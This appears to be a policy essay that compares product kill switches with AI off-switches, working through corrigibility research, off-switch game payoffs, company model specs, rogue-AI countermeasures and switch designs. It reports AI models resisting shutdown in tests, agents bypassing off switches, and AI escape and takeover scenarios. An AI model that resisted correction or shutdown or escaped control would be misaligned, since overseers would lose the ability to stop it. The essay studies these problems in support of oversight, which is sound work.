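The start-up Humane gave its customers less time. It sold the AI Pin, a voice-controlled device worn on clothing, for $699. In February 2025 it announced the sale of much of its business to HP, and ten days later it shut down the pin's servers, so the device could no longer make calls or answer questions. Humane limited refunds to recent buyers, so people who had bought the pin at its launch the previous spring got no refund.

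Both products needed their makers' servers for their main functions, so neither company had to install a kill switch. Makers have fair reasons to close servers eventually, since servers cost money to run and an unpatched device can be a security risk. But makers can build devices that keep their basic functions without servers. When Bose ended cloud support for its SoundTouch speakers in 2026, it kept some local controls working and published technical information that lets other programmers write software for the speakers.

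Buyers can rarely find out how long a device will last before they buy it. In November 2024, FTC staff reported that the product pages for 163 of 184 connected devices (89%), including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks, did not disclose how long the maker would provide software updates. The staff warned that this might break federal warranty law. The study did not measure how often products stop working, and many devices keep running after their updates end. Britain has required makers to state a minimum period for security updates since April 2024, but that period can be very short.

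### Why a company may resist one switch and keep another

Two Alphabet companies, Nest and Google, have treated disablement differently. Nest disabled every Revolv hub on a date it had chosen, while Google hesitated to block individual phones that the police had listed as stolen. Nest made its own decision and saved the cost of running the servers. To block stolen phones, Google would have to act on somebody else's report and deal with the customer if the report was false.

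Companies also adopt locks readily when they would bear the loss themselves. Trustonic, a British firm, locks phones for more than 70 carriers, retailers and lenders in 35 countries, using features that Apple, Google, Samsung and others already build in. Its chief executive, Dion Price, told MPs that a shop that hands over a $1,000 phone for a $100 deposit needs a way to collect the other $900. He said that one Mexican customer had lost 35% of its financed phones to fraud, theft and missed payments, and that Trustonic had cut this to under 1% in 18 months. Price was promoting his own product, but the locks probably work well enough to be worth buying, given how many clients pay for them. Car lenders use starter-interrupt devices for the same purpose.

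In June 2026 the British carriers Virgin Media O2 and VodafoneThree introduced what they called a kill switch for phones stolen from their shops, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). In 2013, American carriers had called such a switch too dangerous for customers' phones.

The contrast is partly justified. A carrier knows which devices are missing from its own stock, but Apple cannot easily tell whether someone reporting a theft owns the phone. A company can also withdraw a voluntary lock that causes trouble, but it must keep a compulsory one until the law changes. California reduced the burden by letting companies choose the technology and by protecting sellers from liability for most hacking. A British rule on stolen phones could similarly protect a company that blocked a phone in good faith on a police report, if the owner could quickly get a mistaken block lifted.

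## What the resistance means for off-switch and corrigibility proposals

Apple and Google hesitated to block phones on somebody else's report, partly because some reports would be false. AI researchers have worked for more than a decade on the similar problem of whether an AI system built to be helpful would let a person who might be wrong switch it off. Their work also helps explain why a company may refuse a switch that would make the public safer.

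### Making an AI accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or reports the failure. It keeps itself correctable as it changes, and builds new systems only if they are corrigible too.

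Corrigibility is hard to achieve because an AI system with almost any goal will accomplish less once someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The system therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, an agent with one shutdown button. The agent pursues its ordinary goal until somebody presses the button, and then gets a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from its ordinary work. If shutting down earns only 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making the two amounts equal removes both incentives in this case, but none of the designs examined in the paper met all its requirements.

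The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" questions whether penalties for deception would work, because a capable agent would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty didn't cover. It calls for a system with no incentive to resist, rather than one that would resist if it could. Kill switch laws mostly restrain the system from outside instead.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot tries to benefit a person but does not know whether a certain action would help, though the person does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

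Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The robot's options then have these average values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops every harmful action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by leaving its off switch alone and deferring to a rational person, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks its planned action could turn out good or bad. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

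But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

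Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In simulations reported in "The Off-Switch Game", the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that systems that let people turn them off will probably generate less value, which gives companies a commercial reason to be wary. It also notes that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide what to do.

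### When the switch holder is wrong or knows less

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for a person who judges good and bad actions with different accuracy. In the example above, let *f* be the chance that the person stops a good action and *m* the chance that they fail to stop a bad one. Deferring is then worth 6 − 6*f* − 4*m*. An increase in *f* lowers this value more than an equal increase in *m*, because the action is more likely to be good than bad.

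All this assumes that the robot understands its own goal correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) considered a robot that might contain a programming error. It chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, an error reverses a sign in the robot's instructions, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54 and always takes the risk. The −50 outcome then occurs in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot could gain from the other 95%.

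Adding a shutdown order did not help, because the faulty robot had no incentive to obey. Programming the robot to obey made the result positive again, at 0.9, until Carey gave the robot a way to avoid the stage at which the order could arrive. Carey concluded that theorems about a robot's incentives are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code is compatible with. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

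| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. The best policy bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person and the person is perfectly rational.

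Sharing all the information solves the problem, because whoever has it can safely make the decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that sharing only some of it, by giving the person more information or letting the person and the assistant exchange limited messages, can make the assistant defer less often. By analogy, a few more safety reports may not be enough to make a regulator someone a company ought to defer to.

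*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a design with mathematical guarantees that an agent will be both corrigible and beneficial. The guarantees assume that the people overseeing the agent stay reasonably vigilant, so even this design depends on whoever holds the switch.

### Why a firm may refuse a switch the public needs

The same calculation can apply to a company deciding whether to accept a government-held switch. In a hypothetical case, keeping a product running has a 60% chance of earning the company 10 and a 40% chance of losing it 10. If officials decide wrongly 45% of the time, accepting the switch is worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 to the company. The company refuses because refusing is worth 6 − 4 = 2.

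Now suppose that a bad outcome also causes a loss of 5 to other people. Without the switch, the average result for society is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. With the switch, good outcomes contribute 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 = 3.3 and the bad ones that officials miss subtract 0.4 × 0.45 × 15 = 2.7, so the average is 0.6. The company's refusal is therefore rational for the company but bad for the public.

If officials are wrong at a rate of *e*, the switch gives society 6 − 12*e*. The public therefore benefits if officials are wrong less than half the time, while the company benefits only if they are wrong less than 40% of the time. Above 50%, both are better off without the switch. So neither a company's refusal nor its financial motive shows whether the switch is a bad idea.

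The analogy is imperfect because the robot's only goal in the game is to satisfy the person's preferences, while a company has its own interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to an employer managing an employee, but note that artificial agents have no inherent conflict of interest with the people they serve. Making a company less certain of its own judgment would not be enough to make it defer to officials with different goals.

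Abuse is also different from error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a robot should let a person switch it off but avoid being switched off by lightning, because the person's decision carries information about whether the robot's action is harmful and lightning doesn't. To the company, an official who uses a switch to punish a critic is more like lightning. Anthropic had reason to fear this in 2026, after a court found that the government had punished it for its speech. A company with that experience will expect a high error rate from any official switch, even one that a fairer administration might use well.

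### The growing cost of stopping

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that switching off a product returns everyone to where they started. This becomes less realistic as customers build their work around AI. The Pentagon considered Claude a security risk but still allowed 180 days for its removal.

If each shutdown costs the company 2 in refunds and lost customers, accepting the switch is worth 5.2 − 10.4*e*, and the company will agree only if officials are wrong less than 31% of the time. If a shutdown costs 5, the limit falls to 18%. If it costs 10, as much as the failure it would prevent, the company gains nothing from the switch even if officials never make mistakes.

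Resistance to off-switches should therefore grow as dependence on AI grows, so a switch will be easier to introduce before hospitals and banks rely on the product. Officials who act early will know less about what can go wrong and may write poor rules. But a company can build and test a way to stop its own systems long before anyone agrees on when the government may order the company to use it.

### What legislation leaves open

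Political resistance can block a law that requires shutdown capability or gives officials the authority to shut systems down, but whether a model accepts being stopped depends on how its developer trains it. Some frontier models have resisted shutdown in tests, and passing the AI Kill Switch Act would not by itself change that. Developers could train their models to be more corrigible without any new law.

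Legislation may be slow in any case. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds in early 2025. The experts had limited hope for most of the 11 kinds of legal and policy measure they considered, and became more sceptical over the three rounds. The findings suggested that broad federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey came before the Anthropic order and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

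Whether training works is less clear. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable trait. It treats this as plausible but leaves open whether the trait would carry over to situations unlike those in training. An emergency is quite likely to be such a situation.

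Testing each agent separately is also not enough. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that limited tests of individual agents do not establish that people can correct the system the agents form together. The paper's worked example does not measure corrigibility, because it covers only permission checks. The paper calls for tests in which agents create successors, to see whether a shutdown order also reaches the successors. Soares and colleagues set the same requirement in 2015, when it was largely theoretical, but companies now sell agents that delegate work to other agents.

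An outside switch and a cooperative model make up for each other's weaknesses. On a hosted service, the operator can revoke an agent's access whether or not the model cooperates. Cooperation matters more when an agent can reach its own controls or act faster than its monitors. Carey's faulty robot is a good reason not to rely on cooperation alone, since the error that makes a model dangerous may also make it ignore an order to stop.

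### Whose order should count

Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility in relation to a system's creators, who in their example also run it. Today a hospital might use an assistant that one company built on another company's model, while the country's government wants the assistant switched off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that choosing between such parties is partly a governance question that engineers cannot settle alone. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. The agent Perez described was submissive, since it shut itself down for a stranger who had changed their display name. According to the review, nobody yet knows how to build agents that are reliably corrigible to legitimate authority and still refuse misuse.

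OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The version of 29 October 2026 added a section on oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model must actively support correction and shutdown. It should report any disagreement with people's decisions, but it may not obstruct their orders or get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task.

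The chain has no separate level for governments. To stop a model, an official would have to persuade or compel OpenAI, or another company running the model, to do it. Only instructions in the Spec have the highest authority, so OpenAI's rules override those of its customers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because training them to decide which instructions served society would mean ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people. That is a reasonable argument for predictable models, but this approach leaves everyone relying on OpenAI to write good rules and follow them.

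Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Both companies' documents describe how they want their models to behave but are not evidence that the models behave that way, and either company can change its rules.

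It may help to treat stopping a model differently from redirecting it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that anyone who can update an AI's goals could make a system that benefits society serve private interests instead, so designers must be careful about who can make which updates. A wrongful stop generally does less lasting damage than a wrongful change of goals, so more people could safely be allowed to order a stop. But even stopping needs some limits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, and Perez's chemical plant is one case where an immediate stop would be wrong.

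The most workable arrangement is probably for a model to accept authenticated stop orders from its operator, and for the developer and the state to act through the operator. If the three disagreed, a court could settle the dispute, so the model would not have to decide who was right. If a model had to judge whether a government order was lawful, shutdown would depend on the model's judgement just when people had reason to doubt it.

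This arrangement fails if the operator is the danger. A criminal running a stolen model will not order it to stop, so the state would need authority over the company that supplies the computers and a technical way to shut them off. SB 1047 would have required the operators of large computing clusters to have this technical ability.

### Stopping an AI outside its developer's control

Critics of kill switches often say that a dangerous AI would evade them. They are largely right about a system that has already copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examined three extreme responses to such a system:

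- setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude to disable electronics
- shutting down the internet worldwide
- using specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system

Vermeer chose options that could in principle work quickly and without international agreement. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the paper found that none of them were reliable, and that all were highly uncertain and risked catastrophic collateral damage. A worldwide internet shutdown, for example, would also cut off many of the people trying to find the rogue system. Governments working together might have better options, such as coordinated searches by the companies that run the world's servers, but they would have to arrange them before the emergency.

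Officials might also not know at first what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week into the game. Finding out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A shutdown order would be of little use during that week, because nobody would know which company should receive it.

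An ordinary off-switch is still useful before a system escapes, while its developer controls the servers. Vermeer's findings make that period more important and strengthen the case for monitoring.

Another approach is to protect the systems an escaped AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a separate RAND paper's optimistic assessment of the prospects for protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such defences worked, they would also help against people who misuse an obedient AI, and against open-weight models that nobody can recall. Nobody would control an off-switch, so most of the political objections would disappear. But defenders would have to protect a very large number of systems, and a single weakness might be enough for an attacker.

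### Designs that could reduce the resistance

A better design can make the switch holder more accurate or reduce the losses from mistakes. The table shows how several such changes affect the example company, which earns 2 on average if it refuses the switch.

| Change | Value to the company of accepting | Highest error rate it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| Each shutdown costs the company 5 | 4 − 11*e* | 18% |
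| A backup reduces that cost to 2 | 5.2 − 10.4*e* | 31% |
| A selective limit prevents the harm but keeps 7 of the 10 in benefits | 6 − 5.8*e* | 69% |
| The government pays 5 for each wrongful shutdown | 6 − 7*e* | 57% |

**Graduated limits** help most if they are selective. Slowing the whole product to half its normal output would halve both the benefits and the harm. Accepting the switch would then be worth 4 − 5*e*, which exceeds 2 only if *e* is below 40%, the same threshold as for a full shutdown. Blocking one dangerous capability is much easier to accept if officials can identify it and the block works. Fable 5's filters were meant to do this, but a reported jailbreak was enough to prompt the June order.

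**Backup systems** reduce the harm a shutdown does to customers, which makes the switch more usable in an emergency. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preserving decision-makers' options, whatever course the technology takes. A backup does both, because it lets officials stop one system without closing a hospital. But it can't rely on the same model or cloud company as the system it replaces, and somebody has to pay for it even though it may sit idle for years. Critical services have the most reason to pay, since a backup would also protect them if their model failed for ordinary reasons.

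**Several switch holders** protect better against abuse than against ignorance. If three officials are each wrong 45% of the time, and err independently, their majority decision will be wrong about 43% of the time. If each is wrong only 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. Adding officials therefore helps little if none of them understands the system, and even less if they all rely on the same faulty report. Adding them helps more against a political grudge, if they answer to different authorities. The same condition applies to shared signing keys for chips.

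Judicial review can deter abuse, but it may come too late to save a business. The courts took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. To avoid such delays, an emergency order could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. Officials could still act at once, and the company would know the most it could lose before a judge examined the evidence. The judge would need technical advisers and permission to see evidence that neither side wanted to publish.

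Drills are comparatively cheap and don't require agreement about who should hold the switch in a real emergency. They would show whether a company can meet a target such as OpenAI's 35 seconds, whether the backups start, and whether officials know whom to call. They would also show how often officials make the wrong decision, which companies and regulators can otherwise only guess. A drill cannot fully reproduce an AI that is trying to avoid shutdown, so a good result would be stronger evidence that the people are prepared than that the model can be shut down.

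**Compensation** could win over a company that distrusts the switch holder. At an error rate of 45%, officials would wrongly stop the illustrative company 27% of the time. A payment of about 1.9 for each wrongful stop would leave the company no worse off for accepting the switch. This would cost the public 0.5 on average, but the expected harm to other people would fall from 2 to 0.9, so the public could pay and still be better off. If the payment were too generous, at 5 for each wrongful stop, the company would accept officials who were wrong up to 57% of the time, although society is better off without a switch once they are wrong more than half the time.

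Compensation also requires someone to decide which shutdowns were wrongful, and officials may hesitate in an emergency if a mistake would be expensive. Liability would avoid the public expense by making the company pay for the harm it causes to others. The company in the example would then have the same payoff as society, 0 without the switch and 0.6 with it, and would accept the switch. But this works only if the company can pay, and the disasters that worry supporters of kill switches could cost more than any company has.
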